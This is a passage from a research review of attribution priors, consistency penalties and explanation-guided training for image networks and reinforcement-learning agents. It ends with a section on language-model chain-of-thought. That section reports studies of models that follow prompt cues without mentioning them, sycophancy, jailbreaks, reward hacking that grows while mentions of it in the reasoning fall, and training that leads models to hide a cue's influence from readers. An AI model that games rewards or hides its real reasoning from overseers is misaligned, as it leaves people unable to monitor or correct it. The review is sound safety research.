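| Region search | 82.58% | 38.75 | 40.87% | 36.74% | 21.09% |

Much of the gain comes from fine-tuning itself. The region search improved ImageNet accuracy by 1.14 points over the pretrained network, but plain fine-tuning alone improved it by 0.71, so the search added 0.43. The two other consistency methods added 0.36 and 0.35 points to plain fine-tuning. R2ET, which keeps the ranking of the most important features stable, ended five points below plain fine-tuning. DRE was designed for shifted data, yet it did worse than the pretrained network on all four shifted tests in the table.

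On sketches the control has the opposite effect. The three consistency methods beat plain fine-tuning by six to seven points, but they beat the pretrained network by only 0.3 to 1.3 points. Most of their advantage over plain fine-tuning therefore came from preserving an ability that the network already had and that plain fine-tuning damaged.

The region search used a learning rate of 0.00005, a quarter of the rate that Jiao and colleagues give for fine-tuning in general, so part of its lead may come from changing the pretrained network less. This explanation doesn't apply to the composite-image and contrastive methods, which used the higher rate. Plain fine-tuning at the lower rate would be a useful extra control. The results also have no error bars, and the region search's lead over composite images on ImageNet is 0.07 points, or about 35 of the 50,000 validation images.

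Accuracy doesn't always improve either. The composite-image and contrastive methods reduced it for ViT-B on ImageNet-100 and for ResNet-50 on the full ImageNet. The small gains on ViT-B show that a consistency penalty doesn't have to lower accuracy, but they don't show that it generally raises it.

### Clean, noisy, scarce and shifted data

An attribution prior adds little when labels are plentiful and the test images are clean and similar to the training images. The theory predicts this, and smoothness penalties lowered accuracy on all three image collections that Erion and colleagues tried. A prior may still help when it contains a true fact that the model has not fully learned from training, which may be why the heatmap penalty of Guo and colleagues beat ordinary augmentation.

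Noise in the test inputs favours priors that spread weight over several features, even if some of those features are useless. Suppose the test inputs in the two-feature example also contain independent noise with variance $s^2$. The error becomes $2w_2^2+s^2(w_1^2+w_2^2)$, which is $s^2$ for the correctly annotated model and $0.5+0.5s^2$ for the model with equal weights. The model with equal weights therefore does better once $s^2$ exceeds 1, although half of its weight is on a useless feature. So a gain on noisy images is not evidence that a model has found the right features.

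Theory and experiment agree best when labels are scarce. The contrastive heatmap penalty and the Gini penalty both improved predictions in this setting. However, simpler regularisation can also narrow the choice of models, and an L1 penalty on the weights performed nearly as well as the Gini penalty. The added value of an attribution prior is its improvement over simpler regularisation, which is usually much smaller than its improvement over no regularisation.

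To generalise to shifted data, a model needs to rely on features that will still predict the label, and an indirect prior doesn't specify which ones those are. It can help if the shortcut happens to produce rough or unstable explanations, as counting DNA letters did. Quintin describes a more striking case in reinforcement learning, where agents trained to rely only on the pixels that their own attributions rank highly coped far better with visual disturbances. The gains were so large that Quintin suspects a confounder.

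In film-review experiments by Joshi and colleagues, correct annotations made almost no difference on data like the training set but helped on new datasets. Such a gain can be credited to the annotations only if it exceeds the gains from random annotations and from a simple penalty on confidence. The gains from HINT and SCR on VQA-CP did not exceed those baselines.

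## Whether training changes the model's reasoning or only its explanations

An attribution prior penalises a heatmap, and training can lower the penalty in two ways. The network can start to use different evidence, or it can keep using the same evidence while its heatmap changes. Only the first changes the network's reasoning, which here means which features the output depends on and how the output responds to them.

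### Different networks with the same explanation

A heatmap gives only one number per pixel, so many networks produce the same heatmap. Consider a model with a single feature $x$, explained by integrated gradients at $x=2$ with a reference of 0. By completeness, the attribution is $f(2)-f(0)$. This equals 2 for $f(x)=x$, and also for a function that rises from 0 to 3 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then falls to 2 at $x=2$. Near $x=2$, however, a small increase in $x$ raises the first function's output and lowers the second's.

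Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version of this for attribution methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients with one reference or many. A method is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would have alone. Among models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, infinitely many pairs have the same attributions but behave differently near the input. From the attributions alone, a user can't be sure of doing better than guessing whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the prediction. This worst-case result doesn't establish how often training produces such networks, but the researchers found similar failures on eight standard datasets. They suggest repeatedly changing the feature and rerunning the model instead.

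Heatmaps also show only where the network is responding, not whether it is responding to colour, shape or texture, as Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Attention IoU*. If a heatmap highlights a bird's wing, the network may be using the wing's colour or its outline.

Heatmaps can reveal shortcuts in networks trained without an attribution penalty. Serianni and colleagues trained networks on bird photographs in which between 50% and 100% of the birds had the matching background. As this share rose, the overlap between the Grad-CAM map and the bird fell from 0.72 to 0.42, and accuracy on the worst-performing group of images fell from 81% to 21%. But a penalty trains the heatmap directly, and *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) shows that a network's input gradients can change while its predictions stay the same. A better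 heatmap is therefore weaker evidence of better reasoning when the network was trained with a penalty.

### Better localisation without clearly better faithfulness

*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, October 2026) measured both properties after training with contrastive Grad-CAM consistency, the penalty that encourages heatmaps to follow the image. The researchers trained ResNet-50 networks to distinguish three kinds of brain tumour (meningioma, glioma and pituitary tumour), using 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. Radiologists had outlined the tumours, but the outlines were not used in training.

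They divided the patients into five groups and tested on each group in turn, keeping all of a patient's slices together so that no patient appeared in both the training and test data. The table gives averages and standard deviations over the five groups. Region removal divides the image into 70 patches and removes them in order of importance. It resembles deletion, except that a higher score is better.

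| Measure | Ordinary | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.63 ± 1.91% | 94.87 ± 1.56% |
| Pointing game | 27.24 ± 3.76% | 36.02 ± 4.00% |
| Share of heat on the tumour | 11.17 ± 1.60% | 18.01 ± 2.70% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 ± 0.06 | 0.78 ± 0.07 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 ± 0.07 | 0.41 ± 0.07 |
| Region removal (higher is better) | 0.57 ± 0.04 | 0.57 ± 0.07 |

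Localisation clearly improved, but the three faithfulness measures disagree. The areas under the insertion and deletion curves both rose by 0.05, as would happen if the penalised network gave the right class a higher probability on damaged images regardless of which pixels were missing. For meningiomas both areas fell, insertion from 0.96 to 0.90, which is worse, and deletion from 0.69 to 0.41, which is better. Akter and colleagues draw no conclusions from small differences, including the one in accuracy.

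Both networks classified over 94% of pituitary tumours correctly, even though only 3% of the heat fell on the tumour with ordinary training and 5% with the penalty. The networks may have used something other than the tumour. The coarse map may also partly explain the low percentages. At this image size, the last layer of a ResNet-50 has only 12 by 12 cells, so the heat from a small tumour spills over its outline.

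The study has several limits:

- It covers one dataset, one type of network and one explanation method.
- All the training runs used the same random seed, so the standard deviations reflect differences between patients but not between runs.
- It did not measure transformation consistency, the property that the penalty rewards. Akter and colleagues show a few flipped scans on which the maps look more consistent, but give no score.
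- The random crops could be as small as 8% of the image, so some probably cut out the tumour.
- Earlier work had found that the type of tumour in this dataset is predictable without the tumour itself, from the anatomy and the choice of slice. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a network uses the tumour.

The way a test hides pixels can also distort faithfulness scores. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, recommends making a vision transformer's attention skip hidden patches instead of filling them with a fixed value. Skipping patches this way is still uncommon in medical imaging.

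### Explaining the same network with a second method

If training has changed the evidence a network uses, other explanation methods should show the change too. The table gives the share of heat inside the object's box on ImageNet, before and after training with a penalty. The first two rows come from Pillai and colleagues and the rest from Jiao and colleagues, who train on a region search called LIMA and use Grad-ECLIP, a gradient-based heatmap, for transformers.

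| Network and penalty | Method used in training | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, composite images | Grad-CAM: 54.8% → 59.4% | Top-down attention: 74.8% → 75.1% |
| ResNet-50, contrastive heatmaps | Grad-CAM: 54.8% → 71.8% | Top-down attention: 74.8% → 75.5% |
| ViT-B, contrastive heatmaps | Grad-ECLIP: 74.0% → 64.0% | LIMA: 55.1% → 53.4% |
| ViT-L, contrastive heatmaps | Grad-ECLIP: 44.8% → 50.6% | LIMA: 55.5% → 53.2% |
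| ViT-B, region search | LIMA: 55.1% → 68.3% | Grad-ECLIP: 74.0% → 75.0% |
| ViT-L, region search | LIMA: 55.5% → 66.9% | Grad-ECLIP: 44.8% → 50.5% |

With the contrastive penalty on ResNet-50, localisation improved by 17 points under Grad-CAM but only 0.7 under the second method, contrastive top-down attention. Pillai and colleagues present the 0.7-point gain as evidence that the improvement generalises, but it is tiny. The region search has a similar gap on ViT-B, with gains of 13.2 points under its own method and 1.0 under Grad-ECLIP. On ViT-L, about half of the gain carried over, and Jiao and colleagues call the transfer partial.

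The ResNet-50 result can also be read more favourably, because the second method already placed 74.8% of the heat inside the box before the penalty, more than Grad-CAM did afterwards. The ordinary network may have relied mostly on the object all along, with Grad-CAM describing it badly. If so, training usefully made Grad-CAM more accurate but left the network's reasoning much the same.

Penalties that use human annotations leave a similar gap. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023) returned to the digits with grey squares, where the annotations mark the squares as irrelevant. They trained networks with a penalty on input gradients, on Grad-CAM or on both, then measured how much of the square each explanation method highlighted. One of these methods, LIME, fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the image.

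| Explanation examined | Ordinary | Penalty on input gradients | Penalty on Grad-CAM | Both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | 23.1% | 0.0% | 11.9% | 0.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 41.3% | 0.0% | 21.0% | 2.2% |
| Grad-CAM | 38.7% | 13.3% | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| LIME | 59.8% | 32.1% | 33.3% | 29.6% |

Each penalty worked best on the explanation it was applied to or on similar ones. Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting take the remaining highlights to mean that the networks still rely on the squares, but their accuracy figures suggest otherwise. With the input-gradient penalty, the network again matched the test accuracy of one trained without squares. It can hardly have relied on the squares much, so LIME was probably wrong to highlight a third of the square. When two methods give conflicting explanations of a network, either may be wrong, and finding out which requires testing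 the network's behaviour.

### A shortcut that moves with the image

Suppose a hospital that treats the sickest patients prints a watermark on its X-rays, and a network learns to predict disease from the watermark. The heatmap highlights the watermark in the bottom left corner. If someone mirrors the X-ray, the watermark and the highlighted region both move to the bottom right. The mirrored image's heatmap exactly matches the original heatmap after mirroring, so a penalty on the difference between them is zero.

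Crabbé and van der Schaar's theorem about invariant networks applies equally to a perfect watermark detector and a perfect tumour detector.

The contrastive version adds some pressure, but not specifically against shortcuts. In a batch of three images with a temperature of 0.5, if the watermarks end up in three different places after the random transformations, each image's two heatmaps match perfectly and don't overlap with the others. The loss for each image is then about 0.24, the lowest possible value. If one of the other two watermarks lands in the same place as an image's own, the loss for that image rises to about 0.76. The penalty therefore discourages relying on anything that always appears in the same spot, whether it is a shortcut or a tumour. A model can still achieve a low loss by relying on a small mark whose position varies from image to image.

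Cropping doesn't solve the problem either, because a crop can remove the tumour as well as the watermark, and the penalty treats both cases alike. A consistency penalty can help when the shortcut and the object respond differently to the transformation. For example, if the network recognises a printed letter only the right way round, mirroring the X-ray changes the heatmap and triggers the penalty. But in the brain scans, the known shortcuts include the surrounding anatomy, which flips along with the tumour.

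To test whether the model relies on the watermark, someone has to change the watermark separately from the rest of the image, by covering it or pasting it onto another patient's X-ray, and check whether the prediction changes. They would have to suspect the watermark already to run this test.

### Using explanations tied to the output

The region search of Jiao and colleagues selects a region only if it affects the output. This addresses explanations that are unrelated to the network's behaviour, but the network can still rely on the watermark. The penalty applies only when the network is correct and confident and the selected area is small. A network that relies on a watermark is correct and confident on its training images, and one small region is enough for its prediction. The penalty therefore applies to these images and trains the network to pick the watermark first in the flipped copy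 as well.

The link to the output also depends on how the program hides regions. Jiao and colleagues fill them with black, but their networks are mostly vision transformers, so they could leave the hidden patches out of attention instead. Comparing the two methods would show how much the results depend on the black fill.

### Training the model to depend on what its explanation marks

Another reply is to change the model until its explanation becomes true. If a heatmap marks certain pixels as unimportant, the network can learn to do without them. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, do this with saliency-guided training, the same masking method as in the medical classifier for edge devices. They mask the features with the smallest gradients, using random values in images and the previous high-ranked word in text.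 With $\tilde X$ as the masked copy of the input $X$, the loss is

$$\mathcal L(f(X),y)+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(X)\,\|\,f(\tilde X)\big)$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. If masking changes the probabilities of two classes from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.23. Setting $\lambda=1$ worked in all the experiments. Training on CIFAR-10 took about 155 minutes instead of 47, and the method needs twice the memory.

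They tested faithfulness on text with two measures. Comprehensiveness is how far the predicted probability falls when the top-ranked words are removed, and sufficiency is how far it falls when only those words remain. On film reviews, with integrated gradients as the explanation, comprehensiveness rose from 0.265 to 0.306 and sufficiency improved from 0.054 to 0.002. Results also improved for plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. The gains carried over to explanation methods not used for the masking, although all three methods are based on gradients.

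The gains were small on two other text datasets. The sufficiency scores for these datasets are hard to interpret because randomly chosen words scored better than almost every explanation. Ismail and colleagues also ran tests on artificial time series where they knew which features were informative. After the new training, explanations identified these features more accurately for convolutional networks, but mostly less accurately for transformers.

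Ismail and colleagues conclude that feature-removal tests may be unreliable unless one knows what an uninformative input looks like. On handwritten digits, they could replace the removed pixels with the black background, which is uninformative. Filling the gaps with the average pixel value instead gave a different curve, and so did retraining the network after the removal.

The method makes the network rely more on whichever features already rank highest by gradient. If the watermark ranks highest, the program masks lung tissue and trains the network to produce the same output without it. In the earlier example with two identical features weighted 0.4 and 0.6, the program would mask the first feature, which pushes the weights towards 0 and 1. If the second feature is the shortcut, training makes the model worse even though its explanation becomes more faithful.

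### Saliency-guided Q-networks

Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022), in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar idea for agents that learn from rewards. A Q-network takes an image $s$ of the scene and a possible action $a$, and estimates the total reward that will follow. Their method computes an attribution map for this estimate, keeps the highest-ranked pixels as a mask $M$, and blacks out the rest. The first of two added losses requires the estimate to stay the same:

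$$L_C=\mathbb E\big[(Q(s,a)-Q(s\odot M,a))^2\big]$$

The second loss trains the network to predict its own mask. The program blends the scene with a random photograph, and the network must predict from the blended image which pixels mattered in the original scene. Sharper masks make better targets for this prediction, and the features the network learns this way should produce better masks.

The agents trained on five simulated tasks, such as walking and balancing a pole, against a fixed background. They were then tested with new backgrounds, and in a harder version that also replaced the ground and shadows. The table shows average scores.

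| Agent | Training scene | New background | New background, ground and shadows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 543 | 321 | 126 |
| With masking loss | 781 | 647 | 362 |
| With self-prediction loss | 940 | 789 | 375 |
| With both | 938 | 906 | 747 |

In the main comparison, the best existing methods scored 836 and 468 on the two tests, against 906 and 748 for the new one. These gains made Quintin suspect a confounder. The ordinary agent never saw random photographs, which could be one, but the two strongest rivals used them too. One of these rivals, SODA, which trains the network to predict general image features instead of masks, scored 836 and 430. This was slightly better than self-prediction alone, so predicting attributions was not obviously better than predicting something else. Most of the new method's advantage on the harder test appeared only when the masking loss was added. Training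 with a mask that blacks out the background also prepares the network for tests that replace the background, and a comparison with random masks would help to separate this effect from that of the attributions.

An independent test found that the gains depend on the task. *RL-ViGen* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared eight algorithms, and none did best on every task. Saliency-guided Q-networks were ineffective at indoor navigation from a first-person view and did less well at driving, where the controlled car isn't in the picture. Yuan and colleagues explain that the method tends to pick out an agent in the centre of the image and discard the background, which in navigation contains the information the agent needs. But when they moved the camera drastically in tasks with a robotic hand, saliency-guided Q-networks still worked, while nearly all the other algorithms failed.

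Bertoin and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes reasonably good attribution maps at the start, and that they have no formal link between their losses and performance in new conditions. The network learns to depend on the marked pixels, but whether those are the right pixels depends on the task.

### Fitting the model to the explanation method

Quintin used to think an explanation method should be correct whatever the model's parameters. After reviewing these papers, Quintin concluded it is probably better to train the model to fit the method. Someone could presumably train a network to be harder to interpret, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce the most interpretable network, so there should be room to make networks more interpretable. Quintin also noticed that the best-performing methods often train the model this way, including VisFIS, which trains the model's answers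 on partly hidden images.

On this view, a good heatmap has properties that training can enforce. For example, disturbing an unmarked region should affect the output less than disturbing a marked one. Enforcing this does not make every heatmap correct, as Quintin accepts, but it rules out many that are clearly wrong. Ordinary attribution priors, such as smoothness and transformation consistency, don't test for this property.

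Quintin also proposed a way to measure how firmly an explanation method constrains training:

1. Take a dataset in which annotations mark every feature that could help with the task.
2. Penalise attributions to all the marked features, and raise the penalty until the method gives them almost no importance.
3. Measure how much accuracy falls.

If the method captures everything the network uses, the network can no longer do the task and accuracy collapses. If accuracy stays high, the network is still using the marked features and the method is missing it. A larger drop in accuracy therefore indicates a more robust method. Sarpong and Commey describe a less demanding test, which a method passes if penalising its attributions steers a model away from a known shortcut. A method could pass that test and fail Quintin's, because under Quintin's penalty the network can do well only by using the marked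 features in ways the method doesn't detect.

If the marks cover the whole input, methods that satisfy completeness should do better on this test than input gradients, because they still show a dependence when the model's output has saturated.

The test would be difficult to run on real photographs, where nobody can list every useful feature. A fall in accuracy is also ambiguous, because the penalty may simply have disrupted training. When Erion and colleagues raised their smoothness penalty on CIFAR-10 by another factor of ten, accuracy dropped to chance, even though a model can have smooth attributions and still predict well. A method whose penalty only disrupts training would look robust on this test. One check would be to apply an equally strong penalty to features that are known to be useless. If accuracy falls just as far, the test has measured the disruption rather than the method.

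## Indirect and direct supervision of written reasoning in language models

Many language models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can supervise this text in the same two ways as a heatmap. They can train the model for a general property, such as reasoning that stays the same when an irrelevant hint appears in the prompt, or they can reward and penalise particular things the model writes.

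The analogy between written reasoning and attributions is limited. An attribution is calculated from the model with a fixed formula, but written reasoning is an output of the model, and nothing forces it to match the process that produced the answer. Written reasoning can also affect the answer, because the model takes it as input when generating later text, whereas a heatmap has no effect on the prediction it explains.

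In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) checked by hand 1,040 responses in which models had given the wrong answer favored by a cue in the prompt. For most kinds of cue, the reasoning contained no mention of the cue. When the cue was a user's suggestion, only 4% of these responses from GPT-3.5 mentioned it. The rest argued for the suggested answer as if the model had reached it independently.

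### The same response with and without a cue

Chua and colleagues reduced this effect with consistency training, which works as follows:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question with no cue, and the program saves its reasoning and answer.
2. The program adds a cue to the question, such as a user's remark that the answer might be B. It picks the suggested option at random, so the cue is sometimes right.
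3. It trains the model to give the saved response to the question with the cue.

This supervision is indirect because nobody checks whether the saved reasoning is correct. The requirement is $f(g(x))=f(x)$ in the notation of *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be self-consistent. Here $g$ adds the cue. This corresponds to invariance of the predicted label in image methods, not invariance of the heatmap.

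Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 10,000 such pairs, half with written reasoning and half with only an answer, and mixed in 10,000 ordinary instructions. The only cue in training was a suggested answer, worded in many ways. They also trained a control model on its own responses to questions without cues. The table shows how much more often each model gave a particular wrong answer when a cue pointed to it. For the "Are you sure?" and option-order tests, it shows how often the model changed its answer.

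| Cue | Before | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Wrongly labelled example in the prompt | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| Black square beside the right answer in the examples | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
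| Order of the options | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of eight cues not used in training | 43% | 38% | 27% |

The effect of the trained cue fell by 86%, and the effect of the other cues fell by 37% on average. The control accounts for about a third of the 37% reduction, so further training on the model's own text helped even without cues. Training with a single wording of the cue reduced the effect of the other cues by only 20% on average.

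When Chua and colleagues paraphrased the questions, the trained model's answers varied as much as the control's, so the training did not make the model consistent in general. The model may also have learned to ignore some things it should have followed, since its accuracy on tasks that require repeating a user's mistake fell from 52.4% to 45.0%.

### Matching activations instead of text

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared this method with one that matches the model's internal state. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with the user, and a jailbreak is a prompt written to get a harmful request past a model's refusals. The second method, activation consistency training, minimises

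$$\mathbb E_{t,l}\Big[\big\lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(p_{\text{cued}})-h_{\theta_0,t,l}(p_{\text{clean}})\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

Here $h_{\theta,t,l}(p)$ denotes the activations after layer $l$ at token $t$ of prompt $p$, and $\theta_0$ denotes the original parameters, which stay fixed. The average covers all layers but only the final tokens that both prompts share, because using every token made training unstable. The activations come from an ordinary forward pass, so this penalty avoids the gradient of a gradient that most attribution priors need.

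Irpan and colleagues first tested the idea without training, by copying the activations from the clean prompt into Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, as it read the prompt with the cue. This raised the share of questions on which the model resisted a user's wrong suggestion from 49% to 86%. Training with the penalty raised it only to 64%.

Across five models, the two methods reduced sycophancy about equally well. Matching the text worked much better against jailbreaks. It cut the success rate of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9% on one benchmark, which included some kinds of jailbreak that were in the training data and some that were not. The table gives averages over two benchmarks for each measure.

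| Training of Gemini 2.5 Flash | Successful jailbreaks | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Matching activations | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Matching text | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

The harmless requests looked harmful, so these figures overstate how often an ordinary user would be refused. Irpan and colleagues also ran Gemini with reasoning switched off, so the Gemini results concern answers, not written reasoning.

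The two penalties did not substitute for each other. In Gemma 3 4B, matching the text moved the activations for the two prompts further apart, and matching the activations barely lowered the loss on the text. Similarly, in image networks, a penalty on one kind of heatmap left another kind almost unchanged.

Later work has varied what has to match and how the model is trained. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) matches attention weights, among other internal quantities. Attention gives each word a number, so this version is the most similar to penalising word attributions, as *ER-Test* did for film reviews. But it compares two prompts and does not test whether the attention falls on the right words. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) has the model write its own responses during training instead of copying saved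 ones. Sycophancy fell from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% when training on saved responses, and the method largely avoided losses in ability such as a 28-point drop on a mathematics test.

### Ignoring a cue without judging it

A user's suggestion is sometimes right. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with four kinds of consistency training on the same data. They then took questions the models got wrong without a cue and added either a correct suggestion or a wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind more than half the time. Training reduced the influence of both by similar amounts, differing by at most seven percentage points.

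This follows from the loss, which is lowest when the model ignores the cue altogether. It is hard to say how much better a model could do on these questions, because a model that doesn't know the answer has little basis for telling a good suggestion from a bad one.

The effect also depended on where the cue appeared. Every training cue came before the question. Among cues that were about equally strong at first, activation matching in Llama removed 82% of the influence of cues placed before the answer options, but only 17% for cues placed after them. Chua and colleagues had varied the cue's position during training, which may be one reason their results carried over to so many other cues.

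Gupta and colleagues also studied a small group of attention heads, components that move information between words, which were already known to carry cues to the answer. Cues still caused some errors after training. Resetting these heads to their values on the prompt without a cue corrected 60% to 91% of those errors, while resetting random heads corrected at most 12%. Cues therefore still affected the answer through these heads, and training had mostly weakened the signal passing through them.

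After training, one of the Gemma models answered D 54% of the time when the questions contained no cue. A model that always answers D is perfectly consistent, just as a uniform heatmap is consistent under every flip. Gupta and colleagues found that the preference for D explained much of the model's apparent resistance to new kinds of cue.

### Errors that no cue disturbs

If a model gives the same wrong answer with and without the cue, a consistency loss won't correct the error. Training may strengthen it, since the model's own response is the target. Africa and Mani (2026) tested this in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, using models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. The table shows the average change in each fault over 20 runs, in percentage points.

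| Fault trained into the model | Matching activations | Matching text |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Broad misbehaviour after narrow harmful training | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Relying on a shortcut in restaurant reviews | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Both methods greatly reduced the first two faults. Matching activations made sycophancy worse in most runs. Matching text also increased it on average, but that increase could be due to chance, as could the change in the shortcut under each method. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses erratic faults and strengthens stable ones. Exploits of a scoring system varied widely between responses, whereas sycophantic responses followed a fixed pattern of praise and agreement.

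These results are compatible with the earlier ones because the starting responses differed. Irpan and colleagues started with models that usually answered well without a cue, and in their jailbreak experiments they kept only the prompts that the model had originally refused. Africa and Mani's models were often already sycophantic on the clean prompt, so their saved responses were too. The danger also seems smaller for models trained to follow instructions. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points on average in Llama base models but hardly changed in the instruction-trained versions.

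### Hiding the cue

As a side effect, training a model to match a whole saved response penalises it for mentioning the cue as well as for following it, because the saved response comes from a prompt with no cue and so never mentions one. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* that when a cue still changed the answer, both models they tested mentioned it substantially less often after this training. This was true for the trained cue and on average for new ones. Someone reading the reasoning would then be less likely to notice the cue's remaining influence.

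Their alternative, rate matching, applies only to the answer. The model responds many times to the question with and without the cue, and the program counts how often it picks the suggested option. If $p$ is this rate with the cue and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the rate without it, each response to the question with the cue earns the reward

$$r=-(p-p_{\text{ref}})(T-p)$$

where $T$ is 1 if the response picks the suggested option and 0 otherwise. Suppose the rates are 40% and 5%. A response that follows the cue gets −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and one that doesn't gets −0.35 × (−0.4) = 0.14. The reward doesn't depend on what the reasoning contains.

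On new kinds of cue, rate matching reduced cue-following as much as whole-response training did in Llama 3.1 8B, and more in GPT OSS 20B. It did not significantly reduce how often either model mentioned any of the new cues. But GPT OSS mentioned the cue it was trained on less often, so training can still affect the reasoning when the reward leaves it out. Reasoning that looks unbiased tends to precede an unbiased answer, and training can reinforce both.

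### Grading individual steps

Direct supervision of reasoning began as a useful way to catch mistakes hidden by a correct final answer. For example, a model might work out 17 × 6 by writing 10 × 6 = 60, then 7 × 6 = 48, then 60 + 48 = 102. The answer is right, but the last two steps are wrong. A grader that sees only the answer rewards the whole solution, while one that marks each step rejects those two.

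In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues compared the two kinds of supervision on competition mathematics. They trained one grader on human marks for individual steps and another on final answers only, then had each pick the best of many solutions to every problem. The step grader picked correctly on 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for the other grader. The model that wrote the solutions was not trained on the grades, so the grades could not push it toward writing steps that merely looked right.

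Step grading also requires a grader who can recognise a bad step. Chua and colleagues found that 27.2% of GPT-3.5's responses to a broad set of exam questions contained biased reasoning that was internally coherent and supported the wrong answer. A grader without expert knowledge could easily approve such reasoning. Consistency training reduced the share to 15.1% without anyone judging the steps. Even if every step is correct, grading doesn't show that the model reached its answer by those steps.

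### Training pressure on the reasoning

Google studied reward hacks (ways of scoring well without doing the task properly) in an existing training run that had put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features typical of hacks became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

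The 61% drop in hacking-related terms makes the model look far more honest than it was. If the number of hacks grew by 26%, as those features did, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed hacks would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. Much of the drop in terms would then reflect fewer words about each hack rather than fewer hacks.

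Google also examined a comparable run in which the reasoning was not visible to the training signal. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in the first. The first run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

Direct pressure on the text can change what a model writes without improving its behaviour, much as a penalty on heatmaps can change an image network's explanations more than its reasoning. To detect this, developers have to measure the behaviour separately, as Google did by inspecting the solutions. Consistency training can instead preserve an error that appears both with and without the cue. Comparing the two responses cannot reveal such an error, so finding it takes correct answers or some other outside standard, which consistency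 training was meant to do without. Matching whole responses carries both risks, because it copies the model's existing errors and discourages it from mentioning the cue. Rate matching reduces the pressure not to mention the cue, but it can still preserve the errors.
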